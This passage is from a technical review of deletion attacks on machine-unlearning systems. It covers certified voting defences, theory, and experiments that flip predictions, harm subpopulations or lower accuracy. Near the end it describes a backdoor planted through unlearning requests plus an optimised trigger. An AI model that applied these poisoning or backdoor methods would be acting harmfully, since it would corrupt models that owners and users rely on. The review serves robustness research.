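The attacks that Ma and colleagues tested did less harm than the limit allows. These attacks altered features and labels instead of deleting points, so it is still unknown how close a deletion attack could come to the limit.

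### Votes among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains a limit for ordinary deep networks by letting many of them vote, as in SISA. A hash of each training point alone determines which network trains on it. Removing a point does not change which networks train on the others, so it can change only one vote. The limit of one vote per deletion also applies to SISA.

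Suppose the owner of the mushroom app trains 50 models, each on about 1,000 of the app's 50,000 pictures. For one photograph, 31 models vote "poisonous", 18 vote "edible" and one votes for something else. At worst, each deletion turns a "poisonous" vote into an "edible" one and narrows the gap of 13 by two. After six such deletions the count is 25 to 24 and the label stands, but a seventh could reverse it. In general, the number of deletions the system can tolerate is half the vote gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. The owner can compute this number, called a certificate, for each input and be sure that that many deletions or fewer won't change the label.

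Six is a cautious figure because the certificate assumes that one well-chosen deletion can change any model's answer. But it is still far below the 60 pictures that the malicious member controls. With 50 models, the owner can never certify more than 25 deletions. To certify 60, the owner would need at least 120 models, all in agreement, each trained on only about 417 pictures.

More models therefore allow larger certificates but make each model worse. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still correctly labelled and certified.

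| Dataset | Training points | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, 509 changes are 0.85 percent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, nine changes are less than 0.02 percent, and this protection lowers the model's accuracy to only 70 percent. The figures hold even if the attacker picks a different forget set for each test image. An attacker who must harm many images with a single forget set could do no better and would probably do worse.

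*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by training several models on each point. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, there may be little room for further improvement, because both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when they use the most data-efficient learner. The conjecture concerns poisoning in general, so an owner might still do better against deletion alone.

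### Certificates when the attacker may only delete

Levine and Feizi's certificate stays the same if the attacker can only delete, because their proof assumes that a retrained model could vote for any class. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) use a different voting scheme, whose certificate does improve under this restriction. In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, they train each model on a random draw of s points from the whole training set and derive separate certificates for six types of attacker, including one who can only delete.

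Suppose that the mushroom app uses draws of 1,000 pictures, with repeats allowed, and that 60 percent of all possible draws lead to a "poisonous" vote and 40 percent to an "edible" one. The attacker deletes 11 pictures. A draw avoids all of them with probability (1 − 11/50,000)^1,000, or 80.25 percent. The other 19.75 percent of draws can no longer occur. At worst, all of these had voted "poisonous", which leaves 40.25 against 40, and the label stands. With 12 deletions the worst case is 38.7 against 40. The certificate therefore holds as long as

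$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{s} \le \text{vote gap}.$$

An attacker who can alter pictures is more dangerous than one who can only delete them, because the affected draws remain possible and can switch to "edible". Each switch takes one vote from the right label and gives one to the wrong label. The owner therefore needs twice the gap, and with the same vote the guarantee covers only five altered pictures. Chen and colleagues cannot train a model on every possible draw, so they estimate the vote shares from a sample of models. Their certificates therefore hold with a chosen level of confidence, while those of Levine and Feizi are exact.

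Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody study how such voting behaves as the training set grows in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021). They assume that some function in the learner's class labels everything correctly and that the class is learnable without an attack. They prove that a voting learner then still labels most test inputs correctly, with certificates, if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set. The proof covers attackers who replace points and extends to those who add or remove them.

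For k deletions, the simplest version of their construction splits n points into √(kn) parts of √(n/k) points each. With 100 deletions from 10,000 points, this gives 1,000 parts of ten points, and the attacker can affect at most 10 percent of the parts. With 10,000 deletions from 100 million points, it gives a million parts of 100 points, and the attacker can affect at most 1 percent. Each part must be large enough to learn from on its own, so the guarantee means little for a difficult task with 10,000 examples. Gao and colleagues also show that defence can become impossible when the attacker's budget is a fixed share of the data, but the attacker in that proof flips labels, so the proof does not establish the same result for deletions.

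### Emptying the region around a target

Barash and colleagues instead prove what an attacker can achieve by omitting data. In their setting, inputs come from a continuous probability distribution, and a fixed function gives each input one of two labels. For any distribution and any labelling, if their learner gets enough independent training points, its error is very likely to be less than ε above e, the lowest error possible in its class of functions.

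The attacker chooses a target that is truly poisonous and a ball of similar inputs around it. The edible inputs in the ball must have a total probability greater than some γ, where γ > e + ε. The attacker then moves all the probability of the ball's poisonous inputs onto its edible ones and leaves the rest of the distribution unchanged. Since the learner succeeds on every distribution, its total error on this one stays below e + ε. It therefore labels the ball "edible" except for inputs with a total probability of at most e + ε.

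For example, let the ball hold 6 percent of all inputs, 5 percent edible and 1 percent poisonous, and let e + ε be 2 percent. On the altered distribution, all 6 percent are edible, and the learner labels more than 4 of those 6 percentage points "edible". On the original distribution, the learner is guaranteed to label 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points "edible". The theorem also limits the learner's total error to about 3 percent, because only the poisonous inputs in the ball can add to its original error.

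The guarantee is limited because the 3 percentage points consist of inputs that really are edible, and a learner with less than 2 percent error would have labelled at least that many "edible" without any attack. The attack removes the evidence about the poisonous inputs in the ball, so labelling them "edible" no longer increases the learner's training error. The proof does not guarantee that the learner will label them this way, and it guarantees nothing about the target, which is a single point with probability zero. The attack relies on the learner extending the surrounding label across the gap, which learners biased towards simple boundaries often do in practice.

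The theorem also changes the distribution without limiting the change to k points. In a sample of 50,000 pictures, the ball would contain about 500 poisonous pictures, more than twice the cap of √n, here 223, that Barash and colleagues impose in their experiments. For a limited number of deletions, they rely on experiments instead of proof. Deletion also does not quite reproduce the altered distribution, because it spreads the lost weight over all the remaining data. Edible pictures in the ball rise from 5 to 5.05 percent of the data instead of to 6 percent, but this still meets the requirement on γ.

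Barash and colleagues argue that real learners satisfy the premises because a computer can store only finitely many parameter values. This is true but of little practical help for deep networks, because the textbook bound for a finite class requires about a trillion training points to guarantee ε = 0.02 for a network with ten million 32-bit parameters. The proof also takes e from the original distribution, although the learner trains on the altered one. This is safe only if the class can fit both distributions well.

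### Why a stable average can hide a fragile region

The upper limits and the omission theorem are consistent. Deleting every training point in a fixed ball removes a fixed share of the training set, so the number of deletions grows in proportion to the data and exceeds the budgets for which Gao and colleagues guarantee a defence. Their guarantee also covers only most test inputs, and the exceptions may all lie in one small region.

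Errors in such a region barely change an average over all inputs. If the poisonous species makes up 0.12 percent of the app's inputs, mislabelling every picture of it adds at most 0.12 percentage points to the overall error, even though the app is wrong every time someone photographs that species.

The limits on individual predictions do protect small regions, but any limit on the damage from deleting k points also limits what the model could have learned from them. Suppose the app's only examples of the species are the malicious member's 60 pictures. In a regularised linear model with L = 1 and M = 0.1, deleting them can change no score by more than 0.024, so including them can't have changed any score by more than that either. Under differential privacy, 60 pictures can raise the chance of the right label from 1 to 90 percent only if ε is at least 0.075. A vote with a certificate for 60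 deletions would have had the same outcome if the member had never joined.

A model that recognises the species only because of those 60 pictures must therefore lose that ability when the owner removes them and retrains. Pictures of the same species from other members would help preserve it, because the attacker has no right to withdraw them.

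## Experiments on single predictions, classes and subpopulations

The proofs do not show how often an ordinary model relies on a few training points for a single prediction. Experiments suggest that this is common. The evidence on whole classes and subpopulations is weaker, because few experiments separate harm to the chosen group from general damage to the model.

### Changing the label of one input

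For each run on MNIST, Barash and colleagues drew 200 images of one digit and 200 of another, trained a classifier on them, and picked as the target a test image that it labelled correctly. The attacker then removed 20 training images, the most that the study's square-root cap allows. Barash and colleagues retrained the classifier on the remaining 380 and counted a success if it now labelled the target as the other digit. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of attack and classifier, choosing new digits at random each time.

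In the white-box setting, genetic search succeeded in every run against a small neural network and in 80 percent of attempts on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. The IMDB attack could delete at most 223 reviews, or 0.45 percent of the training data if all the reviews were used for training. The IMDB result is the paper's strongest, because the other white-box tests used only a few hundred training points.

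The table gives attack success rates, with a dash for each combination missing from the main results. The artificial data are 400 points scattered around two centres in a plane.

| Training data | Classifier | Genetic search, model known | Genetic search, substitute model | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two digits | Neural network | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, two digits | Support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.15 | – |
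| MNIST, two digits | Naive Bayes | 1.00 | – | 0.80 |
| Artificial | Neural network | 0.88 | – | 0.65 |
| Artificial | Support vector machine | 0.87 | – | 0.48 |
| Artificial | Decision tree | 0.85 | – | 0.90 |
| Artificial | Naive Bayes | 0.58 | – | 0.17 |
| IMDB | Neural network | 0.80 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Three deep networks | – | – | 0.14 to 0.25 |

Genetic search depended heavily on knowing the model. Against the neural network on MNIST, its success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.27 when the attacker's substitute had 8 neurons per layer instead of 16, so the forget sets it found seem to exploit details of a particular network. Deleting the target's nearest neighbours worked better than genetic search with a substitute.

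The CIFAR-10 test used 250 photographs from each of ten classes, which limited the attack to 50 deletions. The attacked models were deep networks already trained on other photographs, and the attacker used a different network to measure which images were similar. The success rates of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.25 were low, but higher than the insertion benchmark that Barash and colleagues cite.

Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of these experiments, which also indicates that the damage was local. A classifier for two equally common digits would lose about 50 percentage points of accuracy if it mislabelled every image of one digit. The attacks must have changed the labels of the target and perhaps a few similar images, while most images of the same digit kept their labels.

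Parts of the design favour the attacker, who could choose deletions from the whole training set. Twenty deletions are 5 percent of 400 points and up to 10 percent of the images of the target's digit. The square-root cap is stricter for large datasets and would allow only 0.1 percent of a million points to be deleted. The main results also include no comparison with random deletion. That comparison matters for neural networks, because the predicted label of a test image near the boundary between two classes can change when the owner retrains from new random parameters, even on the same data.

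Success also varied with the digits involved. Barash and colleagues tested all 90 ordered pairs, counting a 4 read as a 9 separately from a 9 read as a 4. Each pair had only 50 runs, so chance alone can move a measured rate by ten percentage points or more, and only large differences between pairs are meaningful.

### Larger training sets

*Datamodels* (2022) ran a similar test on the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, though to explain predictions rather than to study attacks. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts how a network will classify one test image, based on which training images the network saw. The researchers fitted the formula by training many networks on random subsets of the data. It gives every training image a weight, and the images with the highest weights are the best candidates for deletion. The researchers removed 10, 20, 40 and more of these images,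 retrained each time, and estimated how many deletions would make the networks misclassify the test image on average.

For each of 300 randomly chosen test images, the researchers estimated which training examples they would need to delete to cause a misclassification. About half of the images needed 250 deletions or fewer (0.5 percent of the training set), and a fifth needed fewer than 40 (0.08 percent). The researchers confirmed the misclassification for more than 90 percent of the images by training several networks without the estimated set. This is better evidence of fragility than a single retraining, because averaging over several networks makes it unlikely that one unlucky training run explains a result.

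An attacker would find these sets hard to use. Each set is specific to one test image, and finding it takes a great many training runs. The attacker must also have the right to delete the images in it. Someone who owns a random 1 percent of the training set would own, on average, 0.4 of the 40 images that matter for a given target. An attacker is more likely to own the images that matter after contributing many similar pictures, like the member of the mushroom app with 60 pictures of one species. Neither *Datamodels* nor Barash and colleagues varied the size of the pool the attacker may choose from.

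With the best of the simpler methods for choosing points, which included influence scores and nearest neighbours, it took over 600 deletions per image instead of 40 to get a fifth of the test images misclassified. Barash and colleagues' low success rates on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to their use of nearest neighbours, and a better-informed attacker might succeed more often with the same 50 deletions.

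Two features of the benchmark could make predictions look more fragile than they would be in use. The 300 images were a random sample, so the network may have misclassified some of them even with all its training data. CIFAR-10 also contains near-duplicates. In the same study, crowd workers checked each test image, and for about 10 percent of the images, most of them judged that it came from the same scene as a training image. A network may label such an image correctly only because of its near-duplicate, and most new photographs would not have one.

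In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) searched for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip a yes-or-no prediction. They used logistic regression, estimated the effect of deletions with influence functions, and retrained to check whether the prediction flipped. The table shows their results for models that represent a text by the words it contains. The last column averages over the test texts for which the search found a set.

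| Task | Training texts | Accuracy | Predictions flipped | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 18,000 | 70% | 91% | 177 |
| Joy or sadness | 9,025 | 77% | 91% | 345 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 79% | 78% | 151 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 87% | 60% | 415 |
| Top-graded essays | 11,678 | 97% | 11% | 134 |

Yang and colleagues could flip more of a model's predictions when the model was less accurate. Predictions were hardest to flip in essay grading. This may be because only 10 percent of the essays had a top grade, which left about 10,500 examples to support a prediction of "not a top grade". The essays may also be easier to tell apart, since the model was right 97 percent of the time.

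Flipping a prediction can correct it. In one example, the model had wrongly classified a favourable film review as negative, and deleting a single training review that also mentioned sex and drugs would have corrected the error. For tweets, 30 percent of the original predictions were wrong, so many of the flips may have been corrections. Yang and colleagues also found that a small deletion could reverse some high-confidence predictions, so an owner cannot find all the fragile predictions by looking for low confidence.

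### Attacks on a class or a subpopulation

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion attacks on CIFAR-10 and on Diabetes, a set of 70,692 health-survey responses. They compared optimised deletions with random ones in ten runs with different random seeds. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, optimised deletions succeeded in 67 to 82 percent of attempts on CIFAR-10, and random deletions in 4 to 13 percent. On Diabetes, optimised deletions succeeded in 74 to 100 percent of attempts, and random deletions in 4 to 47 percent. The success rate varied with the model owner's unlearning method, and the 47 percent came from SISA, the only exact method in the comparison. The results table does not give the number of deletions, so readers cannot work out the damage per deletion from it.

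In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues deleted data only from the class under attack, removing 1 to 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images or 5 to 25 percent of the Diabetes responses. The attack succeeded more often as they removed more, while random deletions from the same class had little effect.

These percentages are shares of the whole training set. If Zhao and colleagues used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 5 percent is 2,500 images, or half of the 5,000 in one class. Few attackers could claim the right to delete half the dog photographs in a training set. If most of the Diabetes dataset was used for training, a quarter of the training data is well over 10,000 people's responses. The success rate measures attempts to change the labels of chosen test inputs, not how accurate the model remained on the rest of the class.

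Zhao and colleagues' experiment on subpopulations comes closer to measuring harm to a group. They started with a test point they had attacked successfully, collected the 10 to 50 test points most similar to it in the network's internal representation, and checked whether the same deletions also changed the predicted labels of these neighbours. With 50 points in the group, the targeted success rate was 1.0 on Diabetes and 0.85 on CIFAR-10. An attacker can therefore use one forget set to harm many similar inputs.

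Some details weaken this result. Every group was built around a successful attack, so the rates exclude subpopulations for which the attack fails from the start. The deletions also worked on randomly chosen groups of test points, at a lower rate that Zhao and colleagues call "still impressive". If those groups were typical of the test set, deletions that make the model misclassify most of their members must also cause a large drop in overall accuracy, which the owner would notice. In that case, the experiment shows severe damage to the model as a whole, somewhat worse near the target. The test used approximate unlearning on both datasets, so errors in the update may have caused some of the damage.

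The next table breaks down Zhao and colleagues' transfer results by network. Any wrong label counted as a success.

| Network used to choose deletions | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on VGG-16 | Success on MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

ResNet-18 was the easiest model to attack here, as it was for Barash and colleagues. But their black-box success rate against it on CIFAR-10 was 0.25, far below the 0.98 and 1.00 that Zhao and colleagues report. This is probably because Barash and colleagues allowed at most 50 deletions, chose them by similarity alone and retrained the victim model, while Zhao and colleagues optimised the whole forget set and relied mostly on approximate updates. None of these rates is a general estimate of how well deletion attacks transfer.

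Zhao and colleagues' sequential attack alters training points, so its results are not evidence about deletion attacks.

### Coverage and redundancy

One mechanism would explain most of these results. A prediction is easy to change when few training points support it and the remaining data contain no good substitutes, as with the mushroom species that only one member had photographed.

Cianfarani and Cohen analyse an extreme version of this idea. In their model, every subpopulation has a single label, which the learner memorises and predicts correctly as long as one example remains. Once the last example is deleted, the learner guesses between two labels and is wrong half the time. Spreading deletions across many subpopulations therefore does nothing, and an attacker who knows the size of each one should start with the smallest.

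A worked example shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the number of training examples in each subpopulation. Two subpopulations are equally common among inputs, and the attacker may delete N/2 points. Each subpopulation has N/2 training examples on average, but the actual number varies, so each has about a 50 percent chance of being small enough to erase. An attacker who knows the counts succeeds if at least one subpopulation is small enough, which has a 75 percent chance. An attacker who must guess succeeds half the time. Erasing a subpopulation makes the model wrong on a quarter of all inputs, so the expected error is 18.75 percent with knowledge of the counts and 12.5 percent without it. The example assumes that the model fails on a subpopulation only when its last training example is deleted. This is a simplification, because real networks generalise between similar groups and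 usually get worse gradually.

Zhao and colleagues directly tested how redundancy in the training data affects the attack. They grouped the training points of each class into clusters, kept either 10 or 50 percent of the points in every cluster, and then deleted the same number of points, from two to ten, from each. The attack succeeded more often when the clusters had kept only 10 percent of their points, and optimised deletions did better than random ones.

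This fits the mechanism, but the experiment changed more than redundancy. If a cluster starts with 500 images, the sparse version has 50 and the dense version has 250, so ten deletions remove 20 percent of the sparse cluster and 4 percent of the dense one. The sparse training set is also a fifth the size of the dense one, and a model trained on it may be easier to damage for that reason. A cleaner test would thin out one cluster, leave the rest of the data unchanged, and compare attacks on that cluster with attacks on the others.

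*Datamodels* offers some evidence that deletions can harm a subpopulation even when the owner retrains the model. The researchers looked for groups of CIFAR-10 images that depend on the same training data, and found groups that shared visible features such as pose and colour. When they retrained without the training images most important to a group, accuracy fell significantly on the test images most typical of that group. They did not design the study as an attack or look for the smallest forget set that would have this effect.

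### Work from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have independently replicated Barash and colleagues' or Zhao and colleagues' experiments from 2025 or 2026, or tested the same attacks on much larger models. The closest follow-up, from the same research group as Zhao and colleagues' study, is *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, which describes an attack on a model's confidence. The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, the error was 0.100 before the attack, 0.100 after random deletions and 0.338 after chosen ones. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the corresponding figures were 0.139, 0.191 and 0.353.

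This extends the earlier work to a harder dataset, but the attacker could choose from the training points nearest to each target, which assumes the attacker already controls the data most likely to matter. The owner also used an approximate update. The results also depended heavily on the method for computing confidence. With isotonic regression, a standard way to correct a model's confidence, the attack raised the error on ImageNet-100 only from 0.157 to 0.190.

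Researchers also run removal tests without an attacker, to study how training data shape predictions. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) removed training examples of the same class as a correctly classified test input, then retrained the model from scratch. It used 100 test inputs each from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 50 from RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the two image datasets, the paper's new methods for choosing which examples to remove flipped the most predictions. On RTE, an influence-function method tended to do better when few examples were deleted. An attack that uses only one selection method may therefore understate how fragile a model is.

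Their scoring could also overstate the number of misclassified inputs. Once an input had been misclassified at one number of deletions, the researchers stopped testing it and counted it as misclassified at all larger numbers, so an input that flipped by chance in one retraining run stayed in the total. Other recent tests are very small. One in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used 500 training examples and 100 test inputs.

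Two newer attacks have similar aims but use different methods. *FedMUA* (2025) targets single predictions in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Its attacker shifts the features of influential points towards the target, so the harm does not come from deletion alone. The attack in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a language model lose knowledge about something that no deletion request mentions, and the attacker needs no access to the training data. The paper's review of earlier work lists targeted misclassification through deletion requests only for "traditional deep models". For large language models, it is still unknown how many real training documents an attacker would have to withdraw to change one chosen answer.

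## Experiments on overall accuracy and robustness

Lowering a model's overall accuracy takes far more deletions than changing one prediction, because most inputs have many training points that support the right answer. The best evidence comes from research on data valuation, which tries to measure how much each training point contributes to a model, often to pay the people who supplied the data. To test a valuation method, researchers delete training points from most to least valuable, retrain at intervals and plot accuracy against the number deleted. The faster this removal curve falls, the better the method is at finding useful points. The deleted points are real and unaltered, so the curve also shows how a deletion attack would affect accuracy if the attacker could request the deletion of any point and the model's owner retrained after the deletions.

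### Data Shapley

The simplest measure of a point's value is leave-one-out, which is the model's accuracy with the point minus its accuracy without it. This measure suffers from masking. If the mushroom app's only two pictures of a species are nearly identical, both get a value of zero.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, avoid this by measuring each point's contribution to training sets of every size. Let V(S) be the accuracy of a model trained on the set S. The Data Shapley value of point i is

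$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

A simpler procedure gives the same number. It adds the training points one at a time in random order and retrains the model after each addition. The value of point i is the average rise in accuracy when it is added, over all possible orders. If the two mushroom pictures together raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and either one alone would raise it as much, the credit goes to whichever is added first. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.05.

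There are too many orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou sample some at random. They also stop each run once accuracy is close to that of the full model, and count the remaining contributions as zero. This works because each new point adds less to accuracy as the training set grows. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same pattern. Deleting one point from the full training set therefore usually has almost no effect, since it reverses the last addition in some order. To do more harm, an attacker has to delete enough data to get back to the stage where individual points matter.

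Ghorbani and Zou tested their method on health records from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They trained models to predict a cancer diagnosis from the records of 500 patients who had one and 500 who did not. Accuracy was 68.7 percent for breast cancer and 56.4 percent for skin cancer. It fell when they began by deleting the patients the method ranked most valuable and rose when they began with the least valuable, so the ranking was meaningful. But the experiment is a poor guide to how many deletions an attacker would need, because the skin-cancer model was only 6.4 percentage points better than guessing before any deletions.

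### Removal curves in recent benchmarks

In *Eigen-Value*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared several valuation methods with random deletion. They trained simple classifiers on 1,000 points, deleted the 500 with the highest values, and retrained on the rest. For ImageNet, they used a sample of 30,000 images. The test data always differed somewhat from the training data. For example, the photographs were distorted or came from another collection, or the reviews covered another type of product.

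The table gives accuracy after half the training points are deleted. Nearest-neighbour Shapley is a version of Data Shapley that takes less compute. The last column shows the most damaging method in each test.

| Test data | Random deletion | Nearest-neighbour Shapley | Most damaging method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted CIFAR-10 images | 47.0% | 38.8% | 38.7% |
| Photographs from SUN09 | 69.6% | 55.9% | 49.1% |
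| Book reviews | 82.9% | 65.6% | 55.9% |
| Home and kitchen reviews | 76.5% | 75.2% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 65.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |

In these tests, chosen deletions lowered accuracy by 8 to 27 percentage points more than random ones did. That is a lot of damage, but the tests deleted half the training set, which is an enormous number of requests. The square-root cap that Barash and colleagues set for their attacker would allow 31 deletions from 1,000 points. The benchmark gives only one point on each removal curve, so it does not show how much of the drop the first 31 deletions would cause. Class imbalance may also explain part of the drop, if the most valuable half included most of the examples of one class.

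The harm depends heavily on how the attacker ranks the training points. In the same benchmark, deletions chosen by a sampled estimate of influence did about as little harm as random ones in most tests. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy was 65.6 percent after these deletions and 65.5 percent after random ones. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) also found that an influence ranking performed poorly, and that the removal curve for leave-one-out flattened early. That study used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which look up the most similar training points and so need no retraining beyond deleting the record. A test in which influence-based deletions do no harm is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because another ranking might have done much more harm.

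Valuing data points takes so much computation that most removal curves come from tiny datasets. *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) used only 1,000 points from each of its datasets for this reason. The results probably overstate how much the same number of deletions would harm a model trained on more data. The Data Shapley values in a training set add up to the total accuracy gained from training, so if two models gain the same accuracy, one from 1,000 points and the other from a million, the average point in the larger set is worth a thousandth as much.

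### Rare and memorized examples

A model has memorized a training point if it classifies the point correctly after training on it but would probably get it wrong otherwise. Memorized points include rare examples, such as the app's only photograph of a certain mushroom seen from below, and mislabelled pictures that fit no pattern. Deleting a rare example mainly affects predictions on similar new inputs, which are usually few, and deleting a mislabelled picture may even improve the model. Deleting memorized points is therefore a poor way to lower overall accuracy, although a rare example may be the right one to delete in an attack on a single prediction.

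The experimental evidence is less clear. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, ranked points by an out-of-bag score, which they treat as a measure of memorization. They computed it by training many models on random samples of the data and checking how each model classified the points it had not seen. When they deleted points in order from the highest score to the lowest, accuracy rose for a while and then fell steeply.

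However, the usual out-of-bag score is highest for points that models classify correctly without having seen them, so those points are typical rather than memorized. *Eigen-Value* found that the points ranked highest by this score lay closer together than those ranked lowest, which fits this reading. Brajovic and colleagues' curve may therefore show that a model can do without many of its typical examples, though not an unlimited number. When Choi and colleagues deleted the top half by the same kind of score, accuracy on one photograph collection was 76.2 percent, compared with 95.9 percent after random deletion.

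### Data pruning and redundancy

Unlike an attacker, researchers who prune data try to delete as much as they can while keeping accuracy high, so that later training runs take less computation. Brajovic and colleagues started with 1,000 training points from each of six datasets and kept between 50 and 300 of them. To choose these, they estimated how much each point helped with each validation example, then looked for a set that helped with as many examples as possible. The table gives average accuracy over 25 runs for four of the datasets.

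| Task | 300 random points kept | 50 random points kept | 50 chosen points kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 94.3% | 84.9% | 93.3% |
| Film reviews | 78.2% | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| Census records | 73.4% | 65.5% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.3% | 31.5% | 43.1% |

Fifty well-chosen film reviews were as useful as 300 random ones. In a larger test on Fashion-MNIST, 5 percent of the 60,000 training pictures was enough for high accuracy, and keeping more brought no further benefit. CIFAR-10 was less redundant, and even the best 50 photographs gave a much worse model than 300 random ones.

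An attacker who deletes the 50 best reviews may not cripple the film-review model. Those 50 are enough to train it, but the other 950 may well contain another set that works almost as well. The experiments suggest this, because runs that kept different points still reached similar accuracy. On average across the datasets, only 0.2 percent of the points were in the chosen set in most runs at all six sizes, though some of this variation is probably noise in the estimates.

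Brajovic and colleagues analyse a simple model that makes the difference between pruning and attacking precise. The training points fall into clusters, each supporting its own group of test inputs. As in Cianfarani and Cohen's simplified model, the classifier gets the whole group right as long as one point in the cluster remains. An owner who prunes the data can therefore keep one point per cluster without losing accuracy, while an attacker has to delete every point in a cluster to do any harm.

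Suppose a cluster of c training points supports a share m of the test inputs. Erasing the cluster takes c deletions and lowers accuracy by m, an average of m/c per deletion, which is also the Data Shapley value of each point in the cluster. If the training and test data have the same mix, m equals c/n for every cluster, where n is the number of training points. An attacker who deletes k points can then lower accuracy by at most k/n. Deleting 500 of the mushroom app's 50,000 pictures would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

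The attacker can do more damage when the mix of species in the training set differs from the mix people photograph. The malicious member's 60 pictures of the poisonous species are 0.12 percent of the training set. If the species makes up 3 percent of what people photograph in autumn, deleting those 60 pictures lowers accuracy by three percentage points in this model, 25 times as much as would be possible if the two mixes matched.

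Even correct Data Shapley values can mislead an attacker in this model. For example, suppose eight training points form clusters of three, two, two and one, and each cluster supports a quarter of the test inputs. The single point is worth 25 percentage points of accuracy, and each point in a pair is worth 12.5. With three deletions, removing the single point and both members of one pair lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, but removing the single point and one member of each pair lowers it by only 25, although both sets have the same total value.

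Deleting many low-value points together can also do a lot of damage. Brajovic and colleagues deleted CIFAR-10 images in ascending order of Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but gives every subset equal weight. The model did better than after random deletion until about half the data was gone. After that, with the more precise of two sets of value estimates, accuracy fell well below the random baseline. Points in a large cluster have low individual values because they can replace one another, so deleting the lowest-value points first can remove the entire cluster.

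The most harmful forget set also depends on how many points the attacker can delete. In pruning, the points worth keeping at one dataset size were not always worth keeping at another, and the same should hold for the points an attacker would delete. If an attacker can delete only 5 percent of the data, the top points on a list made for deleting half of it may not be the most harmful choice.

These results suggest that when an owner retrains on redundant data, an attacker usually has to delete at least several percent of the training set to lower overall accuracy by several points. Fewer deletions can be enough if they remove a small cluster of examples that the model relies on for many inputs. Huang and colleagues caused a near-total collapse in *Unlearn and Burn*, but they used invalid requests rather than deleting real data, so their result is not a counterexample.

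### Making a model respond to a trigger

A model can keep most of its accuracy and still become easier to manipulate. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a model give the label an attacker wants, but only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually create backdoors by planting doctored training data, but *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who contributes only genuine pictures, asks the model's owner to unlearn some of them, and later adds a faint trigger to pictures that the model classifies.

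This part of the method is a deletion attack because it removes whole, unaltered training points. Unlike the attackers in the removal experiments, the attacker here also needs to alter inputs after the update. Liu and colleagues search for the forget set and the pattern together, so that each suits the other.

Their CIFAR-10 model was 91.0 percent accurate before any deletion. The table shows the results after approximate unlearning. The trigger success rate is the share of altered pictures from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

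| Unlearning method | Attacker's share of training data | Training data deleted | Accuracy on normal pictures | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order update | 10% | 2.1% | 87.1% | 72.3% |
| First-order update | 50% | 4.1% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| Inverse-Hessian update | 10% | 2.7% | 88.8% | 64.7% |
| Inverse-Hessian update | 50% | 4.3% | 84.6% | 80.9% |

In the comparison runs, which used a random pattern and the same number of random deletions, the success rate was about 2 percent. These runs changed both the deletions and the pattern. An optimised pattern can often fool a model even without a deletion attack, so the pattern alone may explain some of the difference. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need to test the optimised pattern on the original model and on a model updated after random deletions.

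The attack also requires a lot of data. Even 2.1 percent of CIFAR-10 is 1,050 pictures, which the attacker chose from 5,000 of their own. When the attacker controlled half the training data, the first-order update lowered accuracy on normal pictures by 12 points, enough for most owners to notice. Random deletions of the same size lowered it by almost six points. Retraining without a random 4 percent of the pictures would probably lower accuracy much less, so the update itself seems to have caused some of the loss.

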